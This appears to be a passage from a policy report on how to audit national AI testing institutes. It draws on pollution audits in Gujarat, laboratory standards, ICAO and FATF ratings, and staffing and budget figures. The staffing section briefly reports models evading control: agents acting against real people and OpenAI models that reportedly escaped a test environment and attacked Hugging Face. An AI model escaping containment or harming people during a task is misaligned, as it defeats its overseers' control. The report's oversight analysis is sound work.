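The 737 MAX is a single case, and nobody can test what would have happened with a more independent regulator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to showing how much an auditor's dependence on a company distorts the results. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on a scheme that requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit.

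Under the ordinary rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit one plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000.

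The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges also backchecked a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. They returned to the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 35,000 rupees per audit to the least accurate quarter of auditors and 52,500 to the most accurate half.

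Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took backcheck readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary rules. This showed how bad those audits were:

| Particulate readings at plants under the ordinary rules | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors' reports showed many readings just under the limit, which had at least three possible explanations. The auditors might have been inventing numbers. The plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, which is legal and sensible. Or a captured regulator might have set the limit where the plants could narrowly meet it. The backchecks showed that the auditors were inventing numbers, because the true readings did not bunch below the limit. An AI auditor who sees model after model finish just below a danger threshold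 would face a similar problem, and could not identify the cause from the reports alone.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one. A lack of skill cannot explain that difference, because these firms could evidently produce more honest readings when they had a reason to.

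About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut back. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary rules account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the highest readings are capped. Plant operators had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of roughly a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

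The treatment combined several changes, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence on the bonuses. Auditors in the treatment group began to report distinctly higher pollution when the bonuses started, while reports from the other group hardly changed. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, backchecks alone would give auditors weak incentives if plants still chose them, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

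### When access replaces the fee

The state funds a government testing institute, so the developer isn't paying for the evaluation. But if access is voluntary, the developer controls it, and the institute needs access about as badly as the Gujarat auditors needed their fees. An institute that publishes an embarrassing finding may get the next model four days before release instead of four weeks. Its tests would then be worse and its advice less useful to ministers. The head of the institute can foresee this even if the company makes no threat, and so has a reason to word the current report gently.

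This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that the British or American testers have softened their assessments. But Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, and that they usually grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They worry that companies will shop for favourable auditors, and recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent it. They are mostly concerned with private auditors, but a developer that can choose among a dozen national institutes could shop in the same way.

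A legal right to test would remove only part of the problem. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it still depended on Boeing to say what was new about the aircraft. An AI institute with full statutory powers would also depend on the developer to tell it about a late round of training or a new tool, unless its staff knew enough to ask.

The Gujarat reforms would be harder to copy in AI than they sound. Another team could rerun the evaluation as a backcheck. But random assignment would prevent both the developer and its government from choosing the tester, which is hard to imagine while the US government wants a say over who tests American models first. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts of the reform depend on one another, an international auditor who reran some tests but let developers decide who gets access might change little. Honest reports may also do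 less good than they did in Gujarat, since neither the British nor the American institute can stop a release.

Defenders of voluntary access reasonably reply that cooperation yields better information. A developer that trusts the testers may show them unfinished models, explain odd results and admit to known weaknesses, whereas one compelled by law may send only what the statute lists. Trager and colleagues similarly see an advantage in having national regulators deal with local firms under their certification scheme, because the regulators could respond quickly when a firm broke the rules.

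The aviation evidence supports part of this reply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry and gain expertise by doing so, and that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. Some of the harm came from too little contact between the FAA and the Boeing employees who held delegated powers. These employees were supposed to try to resolve questions inside Boeing first, and if they were permitted to talk to the FAA, they had to file a summary of the conversation. The panel wanted them to be able to speak to the FAA's specialists directly and without fear of reprisal.

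Boeing and the FAA worked together on the 737 MAX for about five years, but the FAA did not get a clear account of MCAS. Cooperation works well for the subjects a company wants to discuss. A legal right to a minimum of access seems a better foundation, because evaluators would not have to earn that minimum by being agreeable, and developers could still volunteer more.

Closeness also does less damage if the evaluator sets the threshold before testing and records what the developer asked it to change. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. An auditor reading this record might find that the evaluator accepted forty comments, all of which made the model look safer. That could be a result of capture or of honest correction, because a developer has little reason to point out mistakes in its own favour. The auditor would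 have to check whether the comments were right.

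## Reviewing documents, and the problem of compliance on paper

Documentation review means judging an evaluation from its plans, records and reports, without watching the test or repeating it. For example, if all forty of a developer's comments on a draft make its model look safer, an auditor will start with the evaluator's records to check whether the comments were right. Documentation review is probably the cheapest check, because the auditor needs neither the model nor much computing power. Its weakness is that the evaluator writes the records and knows who will read them.

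### The evaluation file

A complete file for the test with forty practice servers would begin with the plan, which should name the risk, the threshold and the number of attempts, and carry a date showing that the staff set them before testing. The file should then identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards the developer had switched on. It should also contain the prompts, the tools, and the time limit and token budget for each attempt.

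The file also needs the raw transcript of every run, including runs that crashed or that the staff stopped early. If the staff departed from the plan, they should record what they changed, when and why. They should also explain how they reached a verdict from the count of solved servers, and list what the developer asked them to change in the draft.

An auditor with such a file could catch most gross failures, such as a tool crash counted as evidence of safety. With several files, the auditor could also spot unequal treatment of domestic and foreign models.

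Three attempts at each of forty servers, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use six billion tokens, so nobody will read the whole file. The auditor could read a random sample of transcripts, or use another AI model to search for refusals and broken tools and then read the runs it flags. Either way, the auditor has to choose the sample, because an evaluator with something to hide would choose a flattering one.

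### The laboratory standard

Laboratories in other fields have kept files like this for decades. ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, including those that test drinking water or concrete. It requires a laboratory to keep enough information for somebody to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Staff must record their observations as they make them, and the records must identify who did the work and who checked it. If somebody amends a record, the laboratory must keep both versions and note who made the change and when.

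Much of this would transfer easily to AI. An evaluator that followed the rule on amendments would keep the testers' draft alongside the final version of its report, so a late change to the verdict would be visible. The standard also requires a laboratory's report to state that the results relate only to the items tested. An AI evaluator that included the same statement would remind ministers that the result covers one version of the model.

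A laboratory that declares a pass or fail under ISO/IEC 17025 must document its decision rule for handling measurement uncertainty. If the threshold is breaking into eight of forty servers, the rule would specify how to classify a model that breaks into seven. Chance could easily account for a difference of one server, so an evaluator who treats seven as a clear pass should have stated that beforehand.

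Other parts of the standard fit AI less well. A laboratory may depart from its method only if it documents and justifies the change and its customer accepts it. If the developer counts as the customer, this rule gives it a say over changes to the test of its own model. To avoid this, the national evaluator would have to treat the government, or whoever will rely on the result, as its customer.

A laboratory that invents its own method must validate it, which means showing that the method suits its purpose. A chemist can do this by testing the method on a sample of known composition. AI testers have few equivalents of such a sample, because nobody knows the full ability of a frontier model in advance.

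The standard doesn't specify how much effort testers should put into evaluating an AI model. If an evaluator's written method allows one attempt per server, staff who follow it exactly and keep complete records would satisfy every record-keeping rule. An auditor could object only that the method was never properly validated, and would need expert judgement about AI, not just a checklist, to do so.

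### What the auditor can confirm

An auditor can confirm some entries in the file without trusting the evaluator. For example, the evaluator could send the auditor a cryptographic hash of the test plan before testing starts. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Almost any change to the document produces a different code, so if the plan in the file later produces the same code, nobody has rewritten it to suit the results.

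| Part of the file | What the auditor can confirm | What the auditor has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Its wording and date, if the evaluator sent a hash beforehand | That the team had not already tried the test informally and seen the likely score |
| Model version | The version name that the developer's system returned | That the name referred to the same model throughout |
| Transcripts | The attempts, faults and solved servers in the runs on file | That the file includes every run |
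| Departures from the plan | That somebody gave a reason, and whether it makes sense | That it was the real reason |
| Verdict | Whether it follows from the recorded results | That nobody put pressure on the team |

The model version is harder to verify than it looks. An evaluator who reaches the model through the developer's servers can see the model's name but not its weights, and the developer could change the model without changing the name. An evaluator who holds a copy of the weights can compute their hash, and anyone can compare it with the hash of an openly released model.

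Missing runs can change a verdict. The model that averages about 22% with three attempts per server should fail against the 20% threshold, but it will score below 20% by luck in about 31% of tests. A team that runs the whole test five times and files only the lowest score, with genuine transcripts, could pass the model about 85% of the time.

To catch this, the auditor needs records kept by someone other than the evaluator. If the evaluator ran the full test five times and filed only one run, there would be 600 attempts but only 120 in the file. The auditor could find the difference in the developer's usage logs for the evaluator's account, or in the bill from a cloud computing company. The developer's logs are less reassuring if the developer also wanted the model to pass.

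Even an evaluator that keeps a record of every run can meet the written requirements without doing the work they are meant to ensure. This is paper compliance, and it does not have to be dishonest. A new institute with few staff and an audit next spring may well write the procedures on the auditor's list before it improves its tests. Aviation and finance offer some evidence of how much better a country's paperwork can be than its practice.

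### ICAO's 790 questions

ICAO audits the government bodies that oversee aviation in its member states, and does not directly audit airlines or manufacturers. Its auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a national oversight system, which range from having an aviation law to fixing known safety problems.

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the 2020 edition, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers audits from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and receives the answer "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory". A question can also be inapplicable, as questions about aircraft manufacturing are in a country that makes no aircraft. If the auditors can't get enough evidence of compliance, they record a deficiency. The overall score is a simple percentage:

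Score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Every question counts equally in this score. If all 790 questions applied to a country, it could fail 71 and still score 91%, the same rounded figure as the United States had when it approved the 737 MAX. The 71 failures might be scattered gaps in paperwork, or might include most of the questions about inspecting airlines. ICAO also calculates separate scores for each critical element, for implementation, and for the questions that matter most to operational safety. These scores are more informative than the overall percentage.

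Between 2014 and 2024, the average overall score of 159 states rose from 62.47% to 68.67%. The averages for the eight elements show where the progress came from:

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
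| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

ICAO calls the first five elements "establishment", because they cover what a state has to set up, and the last three "implementation", because they cover how the state uses it. Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the establishment elements and about 3.7 on the implementation elements, so states improved much more at building oversight systems than at using them.

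That pattern fits paper compliance but doesn't prove it. A state has to hire inspectors before it can inspect, so improvements in surveillance may come later. Legislation also rose no faster than surveillance, and the gap between them stayed at about 15 points. Staffing grew fastest, and because it costs money, it is hard to dismiss as paperwork.

In 2024, the states in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region averaged 84.5% for legislation, and those in its Western and Central African region averaged 82.6%. For resolving safety issues, the averages were 70.5% and 35.7%. Someone who read only the aviation laws would have thought the two regions were about equally good.

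Countries can also adopt good rules without being able to maintain them. ICAO saw legislation improve in states that adopted or adapted regulations from elsewhere, but 35% of these states had no full process for keeping the regulations up to date. The same could easily happen with AI testing. A government could quickly copy the British institute's published methods, but it will need to revise them with each new generation of models.

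When a state reports that it has fixed a problem, ICAO sometimes reviews the evidence off-site. It limits these reviews to questions that don't require a visit, mainly whether laws, regulations, policies and procedures exist. An AI auditor who worked only from documents would probably face much the same limit, so the audit would mostly cover the subjects on which states find it easiest to do well.

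### FATF's two ratings

FATF separates laws from results more sharply. It sends experts from other governments to evaluate each country's defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. The experts give 40 ratings for technical compliance, which is whether the country has the laws, powers and institutions that FATF recommends. They give another 11 for effectiveness, which is whether the system achieves outcomes such as prosecuting and punishing money launderers. Both scales have four grades, and the top two count as satisfactory.

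FATF used to concentrate on countries' laws, but experience showed that "having the laws in the books is not enough", according to *Mutual Evaluations*, its outline of the process. Assessors now spend about four months checking a country's laws and regulations from documents, then visit the country and concentrate on effectiveness.

Under the assessment methodology that FATF (2022) adopted for its current round, a country has to prove that its system is effective, and assessors who don't receive evidence of this must conclude that it isn't. This would be a good rule for AI. An institute that couldn't show how many attempts it had allowed would get no credit for having tested the model thoroughly.

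The two ratings often differ. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) looked at 120 jurisdictions evaluated since 2013. On average, 76% of their technical ratings were satisfactory, compared with 21% of their effectiveness ratings. The averages were 85% and 43% for FATF members, and 73% and 14% for members of its regional partner bodies. The report's summary describes the 76% as a share of countries, but the chart behind it shows averages of ratings.

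Part of this gap arises because FATF's technical ratings include later upgrades, while its effectiveness ratings all date from the original evaluations. Countries can earn upgrades by passing new laws after an evaluation, so the comparison matches many countries' current laws with their older results. For the recommendation on assessing risk, upgrades alone raised the share of satisfactory ratings from just over half to 75%.

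The gap is too large for dates alone to explain, though. About half of the jurisdictions had adequate laws on disclosing who really owns a company, but only 9% were applying them effectively. FATF complained that many countries still take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws instead of focusing on results.

The same report gives an example of documents produced for an inspection. FATF expects every country to assess its own money-laundering risks and act on what it learns. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment in the year before the evaluators arrived, and for more than half it was their first. Many governments therefore had not had time to act on the findings. An AI institute might similarly finish its manual on elicitation a month before the audit.

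The current round of evaluations puts more weight on results. FATF planned to evaluate countries more often, pay more attention to each country's largest risks, and check specific actions in its follow-up. In February 2026, it announced that relevant countries would receive a timebound "Roadmap" of the main steps to make their systems more effective (FATF, 2026).

By 26 May, FATF (2026) had listed the new ratings of seven countries. Both sets of ratings come from the same evaluation, so they avoid the problem with dates:

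| Country | Satisfactory technical ratings (of 40) | Satisfactory effectiveness ratings (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Across the seven countries, about 93% of the technical ratings were satisfactory, compared with 56% of the effectiveness ratings. Seven countries are too few to show whether the world has improved since 2022, but they do show that technical ratings are a poor guide to effectiveness. Austria and Latvia have the same number of satisfactory technical ratings, but Latvia has more than three times as many for effectiveness. Different bodies led the two countries' evaluations, so stricter marking might account for some of the difference.

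Some of the low scores describe systems that work at least in part. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rates the country "moderate" rather than "low" on all nine outcomes where it fell short, which means it achieves each one to some extent but needs major improvements. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) describes a "competent and coordinated regime" but calls for more consistent results.

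FATF has also been willing to criticise its most powerful member. In December 2026, Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that FATF and two other international bodies had found shortcomings in US efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing. The evaluation (FATF, 2026) included a visit to the country in March. This is encouraging for AI, since an audit of national testing would be of limited use if auditors could not criticise the United States.

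A rating for effectiveness is still open to a subtler kind of paper compliance. Assessors rely heavily on cases and statistics that the country supplies, and a government that expects them to count prosecutions can prosecute many trivial cases. The FATF methodology warns assessors that a high level of outputs does not always help achieve the desired outcome. For AI testing, the equivalent output would be the number of models evaluated. An institute could report that it had evaluated thirty models even if it gave each one only a single attempt per server.

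### Do better scores mean fewer accidents or less crime?

An audit score is more useful if it predicts outcomes people care about, such as whether aircraft crash. ICAO marked the audit programme's 25th year with a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. One line shows the accidents that occurred, and the other projects how many would have occurred if the accident rate had stayed at its 1975–1999 low while traffic grew as it did.

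The projection uses the best rate from the earlier period, which is a cautious choice. But it also assumes that flying would have become no safer after 1999 without the audits, which is hard to believe because aircraft, navigation and pilot training would have improved anyway. The chart would look much the same if the audits had done nothing. ICAO itself says that other factors contributed, including better technology.

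There is no useful comparison group either. ICAO has audited 187 of its 193 member states, all except Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. A difference in accident records between these six and the audited states could not reasonably be attributed to auditing.

A better study would test whether accidents became rarer in a country after its score rose, compared with similar countries whose scores had not changed. This would still be difficult because fatal accidents are so rare that a small country with poor oversight can go ten years without one. A richer country may also have both a higher score and newer aircraft, so a correlation between scores and safety wouldn't show that good oversight made flying safer.

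It's also unclear how steady the scores are. Among 89 repeat audits under the current programme, 50 gave a higher score than before, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 gave a lower one, by an average of 15.34. ICAO treats the net gain of 4.94 points as a sign that the programme works, but the individual changes are very large. Some regulators may have improved or declined that much, or part of the change may come from revised questions or different auditors, in which case a ten-point difference between two countries means little. ICAO's averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

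Comparing ratings with outcomes is even harder for money laundering, because successful laundering goes undetected and nobody has a reliable count of the money laundered. A rise in convictions could mean more crime or better policing.

This problem would be even worse for an auditor of AI evaluations. Governments test models mainly to prevent disasters that have not yet happened, so a decade without an AI-designed epidemic would be little evidence of whose testing was good. The auditor could get a much more useful measure by checking whether other teams find dangerous abilities that a national evaluator missed, but this requires more than reviewing documents.

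### Grading national AI governance from public documents

Researchers have begun to assess countries' AI governance by reviewing documents. The most detailed recent attempt is by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report from an expert programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The contributors include staff of AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, and of the British Standards Institution and the safety group SaferAI.

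The report covers 24 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, as of 31 August 2026. Its researchers looked for public evidence of 130 specific facts, such as whether a country has a national safety institute, and answered yes or no to each. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest), on each of 22 indicators, and published the conditions for each tier. They did not combine the tiers into national scores, and they say the results should not be read as a ranking, although the tiers make it tempting to construct one.

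The results resemble those from aviation and finance. About two-thirds of the countries ranked in the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 40% did for adversarial testing and related evaluations, and about a fifth did for controls on deployment.

The indicator closest to national testing, on adversarial testing and safety auditing, depends on only four facts:

- Domestic institutions have published adversarial-testing results for specific models or systems.
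- The country has arrangements for safety assessment before deployment or release.
- Domestic institutions have published test results for whole systems or agents.
- Official guidance on testing methods exists.

A country reaches tier S, the top tier, if the first three conditions are true. The fourth alone is enough for tier C. The results can come from companies' own reports, and none of the conditions concerns the quality of the tests. A country whose evaluator gave an agent one attempt at each of the forty servers and published the score would get the same credit as a country whose evaluator allowed fifty attempts at each. The first country would reach tier S if it also published some adversarial testing and had a rule on assessment before release.

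To guard against the crudest kind of paper compliance, Qiao and colleagues required a record of action, such as an enforcement decision, for indicators that concern implementation. They did not accept a new rule as proof that anyone had applied it. A country can reach the top two tiers for deployment controls only if an authority has initiated a suspension, withdrawal or restriction of an AI system since 2024. Such a record is harder to fake than a strategy document, but requiring it could mark down a country where no system had needed such action.

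The researchers point out that, because they rely on public information, an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. Classified tests, such as the American benchmark of hacking ability, earn no credit even if they are excellent, while a poor test with a published report does, so the method partly measures openness.

Reviewing documents is still useful. A country with no evaluator, no testing guidance and no published results is unlikely to be testing models well in secret, and the tiers would help an auditor find such gaps quickly. FATF similarly holds that a country with poor technical compliance is unlikely to have an effective system against money laundering, but that good technical compliance doesn't guarantee one.

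Public criteria could assess quality better if they covered what evaluation reports contain as well as whether they exist. A reviewer could check that each report states the model version, the number of attempts, the token budget, whether the score was still rising at the end of testing, and whether the evaluator set the threshold beforehand. An evaluator that made only one attempt per server could still meet these criteria, but it would have to disclose this in its report, and a ministry in another country could then decide how much weight to give the result.

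## Staff qualifications and resources

A published report can show that an evaluator allowed one attempt per server, but an auditor also needs to know why. The staff may not have known how much the number of attempts matters, or they may have had no money or time for more. The auditor therefore has to look at the testing staff, their resources, and what happens when they report bad news.

### What an auditor can learn from the testers

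Credentials are the easiest thing to check but probably the least informative. Gujarat's pollution auditors were all certified, yet many invented readings. AI testing has no established credential of its own. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. Such a programme would be somewhat useful in a young field because it would keep out people who know nothing about the subject.

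An auditor can judge a tester's experience better by asking what it involved than by counting evaluations, since a tester who has run thirty may have used the same weak test each time. Useful questions include whether the tester has ever found a dangerous ability that an earlier test missed, and how the method changed afterwards.

Auditors can best judge the staff's skill by watching them work. An auditor could give the staff transcripts in which a tool broke halfway through and ask what they conclude about the model. The auditor could also pick a failed run from the files and ask the responsible tester why the model failed. The tester can answer quickly only if they read the transcript rather than just counting the solved tasks. Blind proficiency tests, in which the evaluator tests a model whose abilities the auditor already knows, give more direct evidence.

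Staff numbers are of little use unless the auditor compares them with the workload. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was far smaller than the delegated organisation it supervised. Such shortages are common in older forms of oversight too. In 2014, qualified staff scored lowest of ICAO's eight elements of aviation safety oversight.

### Skills for each kind of risk

A team that tests a model's hacking ability needs professional penetration testers. They can build practice servers that resemble real ones, and they notice when a model got the secret text through a flaw in the test software instead of by hacking the server. The team also needs engineers who can connect the model to tools and keep improving the setup, because a poor setup will hide much of what the model can do.

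Testing for biological risks requires biologists with laboratory experience who know where novices usually fail, and such people are scarce. A machine-learning researcher may read a fluent set of instructions and not notice that a crucial step is wrong. Human uplift tests also require someone who can design a controlled trial. Some of this work requires a security clearance because the test questions may be dangerous to publish. In a 2026 cost estimate for the American testing center, the American think tank IFP expects the center to develop its tests of chemical, biological and nuclear risks with other departments that already have the experts. That saves money, but the auditor would then need to examine staff in more than one agency.

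Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. AISI studies whether models can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves or evade human control. Testers in this area need to know how to question and modify models, and how to build situations that a model doesn't recognise as a test. No older profession trains people to do this, so most candidates have worked at an AI company or one of a few research groups.

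All three kinds of testing need security engineers to contain the model. An evaluator without good ones may have to choose between a weak test and a dangerous one. AISI learned that it needed these engineers when its agents took action against real people. Developers have had similar trouble. An article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, describes OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

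Skilled testers also need enough computing power. AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For hacking tests, however, computing costs can be small compared with payroll. IFP puts the full yearly cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, which would pay for 35,000 runs at the $10 average that AISI reported for its hacking tasks. An evaluator that employs fifty people should not limit itself to one attempt per server to save money.

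The auditor should also ask how fast the evaluator can spend its computing budget. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers set very low limits on the number of requests evaluators may send them, and evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, often only days. A team with the money for fifty attempts per server could therefore have time for only five.

### Staff and budgets

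Britain's AISI is the best resourced of the national evaluators with published figures. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The £1.5 billion is the value of facilities AISI shares with other users, not a yearly budget.

The American center has much less. Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding. IFP puts the total at about $15 million by including a government loan spread over two years. NIST's budget request lists 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026, only some of which are at the center.

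Dividing each budget by $350,000 gives a rough ceiling on the technical staff it could support:

| Budget for the American center | Amount per year | Most technical staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation for 2026 | $10 million | 29 |
| Allocation for 2026 plus the loan | About $15 million | 43 |
| IFP's estimate for a limited center | $26 million | 74 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 77 |
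| IFP's estimate for all assigned tasks | $84 million | 240 |

The true numbers would be lower, because these leave no money for computing or outside contracts. In IFP's largest budget, computing costs about $5.7 million, equal to 8% of staff and overhead costs.

IFP's estimate may be too low. It assumes that a set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates, which looks optimistic. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved both of AISI's cyber ranges, and a test that one model has solved completely cannot measure how much better the next model is.

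The request for 2027 would add 34 positions to NIST's AI work to expand the center. But NIST, the center's parent, has lost more than 700 positions since President Trump took office in 2025, CyberScoop reports. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which also works on AI, lost about 89 people in a year and now has 289.

The center's leadership has been even less stable. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director in April 2026 and replaced him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The director of NIST took over as acting head. AISI's leadership page also lists an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

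Using public information about the main organisations, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the world's dedicated capacity for evaluating the safety of frontier AI amounts to "only a few hundred full-time employees". Besides the two government bodies, they counted roughly 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The estimate is approximate and nearly a year old, and it excludes the developers' own testers.

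Even if the true figure has since doubled, it is small compared with what certification would require. Ten countries that each wanted 100 technical staff would need a thousand people. An international auditor would have to recruit from the same pool, and each hire from a national evaluator would make that evaluator's tests slightly worse.

### The authority to report bad news

A skilled, well-funded team is of little use to other countries if its superiors can withhold its findings. According to reports in June 2026, the White House had told the American center to stop publishing its test findings. In his *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the administration to let publication continue as far as possible. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

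This doesn't show that anyone altered a finding. The center may still be sending frank reports to ministers and developers, and some findings about hacking are too dangerous to publish. But a foreign government can no longer check for itself whether the center ever criticises an American model. The two evaluations that Budd cites as examples of the center's public work are both of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Publishing bad news about a rival country's models is weak evidence that the center is free to do the same for American ones.

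An auditor should ask who can stop or edit a report, and when somebody last did. The answers are more useful if they come from junior testers in private, because testers who fear repercussions won't speak freely in front of their manager. The former officials who told the Associated Press about the center's informal reporting line to the White House did so anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions.

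A centre established by statute is harder for a minister to abolish after an unwelcome report, although a minister could still replace its director. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the federal AI security centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Testers from the industry

Many of the people best able to test frontier models learned how by building them. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CEPA says that recruiting from leading AI companies has helped build trust between the institute and those companies. People also move from the institute to industry. For example, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the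 institute, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco.

Testers who used to work for a developer know which of a model's abilities tests are likely to miss and which of the developer's explanations are nonsense. They may also have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to work there again. The trust that CEPA praises could make an evaluator better informed but also more lenient.

Burns's removal shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a decision about a conflict of interest. The administration pushed Burns out over ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Removing a director with ties to a developer could reflect sensible caution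 or hostility to that company. An auditor could tell the two apart more easily if the government had a written rule on conflicts of interest and applied it to people from every company.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several such rules:

- Auditors would observe a waiting period when they move from a developer to an auditing body, and another when they move back.
- Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they assess, and everyone else involved would disclose theirs.
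- Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical work under somebody else's lead.

They wrote these for private auditors of AI companies, but the rules would suit national evaluators too. They have costs, though.

 

Making people wait a year after leaving an AI company before they can become testers would exclude those with current knowledge, because a year covers several generations of models. Making testers wait before joining a developer stops them from using evaluations to win a job there, but it also makes the public job less attractive. Requiring new staff to sell their shares is also difficult, because many AI companies are private and a former employee may be unable to sell at short notice. Disclosure should cover rival developers too, since a tester with OpenAI shares has a reason to be harsh on Anthropic.

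The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from other fields. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule immediately and at little expense. But rules do not guarantee good audits. The United States tightened its rules on auditors' independence after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and inspectors have still kept finding audits that are careless or reduced to ticking boxes.

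Higher public pay addresses the conflict by giving testers less reason to leave. IFP bases its costing on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary American civil service scale, and says senior researchers would need more. Some existing legal authorities allow salaries above that scale. Higher pay alone may not be enough, since the Gujarat reform combined it with other changes.

Governments can also recruit from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues point to academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and could train as auditors, although some will also want jobs at AI companies.

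### Testing on behalf of small states

Most countries could not hire such a team at any salary they would be willing to pay. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that better-equipped countries lend experts or share technical tools. AISI already publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Free software helps a small institute start, but the institute still needs someone who can tell whether a poor result comes from a broken tool or an incapable model.

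The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose for the IAIO would let small states pool their capacity. If twenty states equally shared the $26 million annual cost of IFP's limited center, each would pay $1.3 million. Many would be importing the same few models, so one test could serve them all. A developer that would ignore a request from one small state might answer a joint request from twenty.

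The IAIO has a conflict of interest when it certifies those states, because finding its own staff incompetent would embarrass it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a similar conflict. According to Brundage and colleagues, it earned about $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for auditing. The consulting meant it could end up auditing work it had helped to design.

The cleanest solution is to put the testing service in a separate organisation with its own staff, budget and board. That would be expensive when only a few hundred people worldwide do this work, and two small teams might each lack a biologist. Alternatively, the IAIO could run the service and ask an experienced national evaluator, such as AISI, to audit it. But the IAIO would later audit AISI in turn, so each would have a reason to be lenient.

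## Witnessed tests

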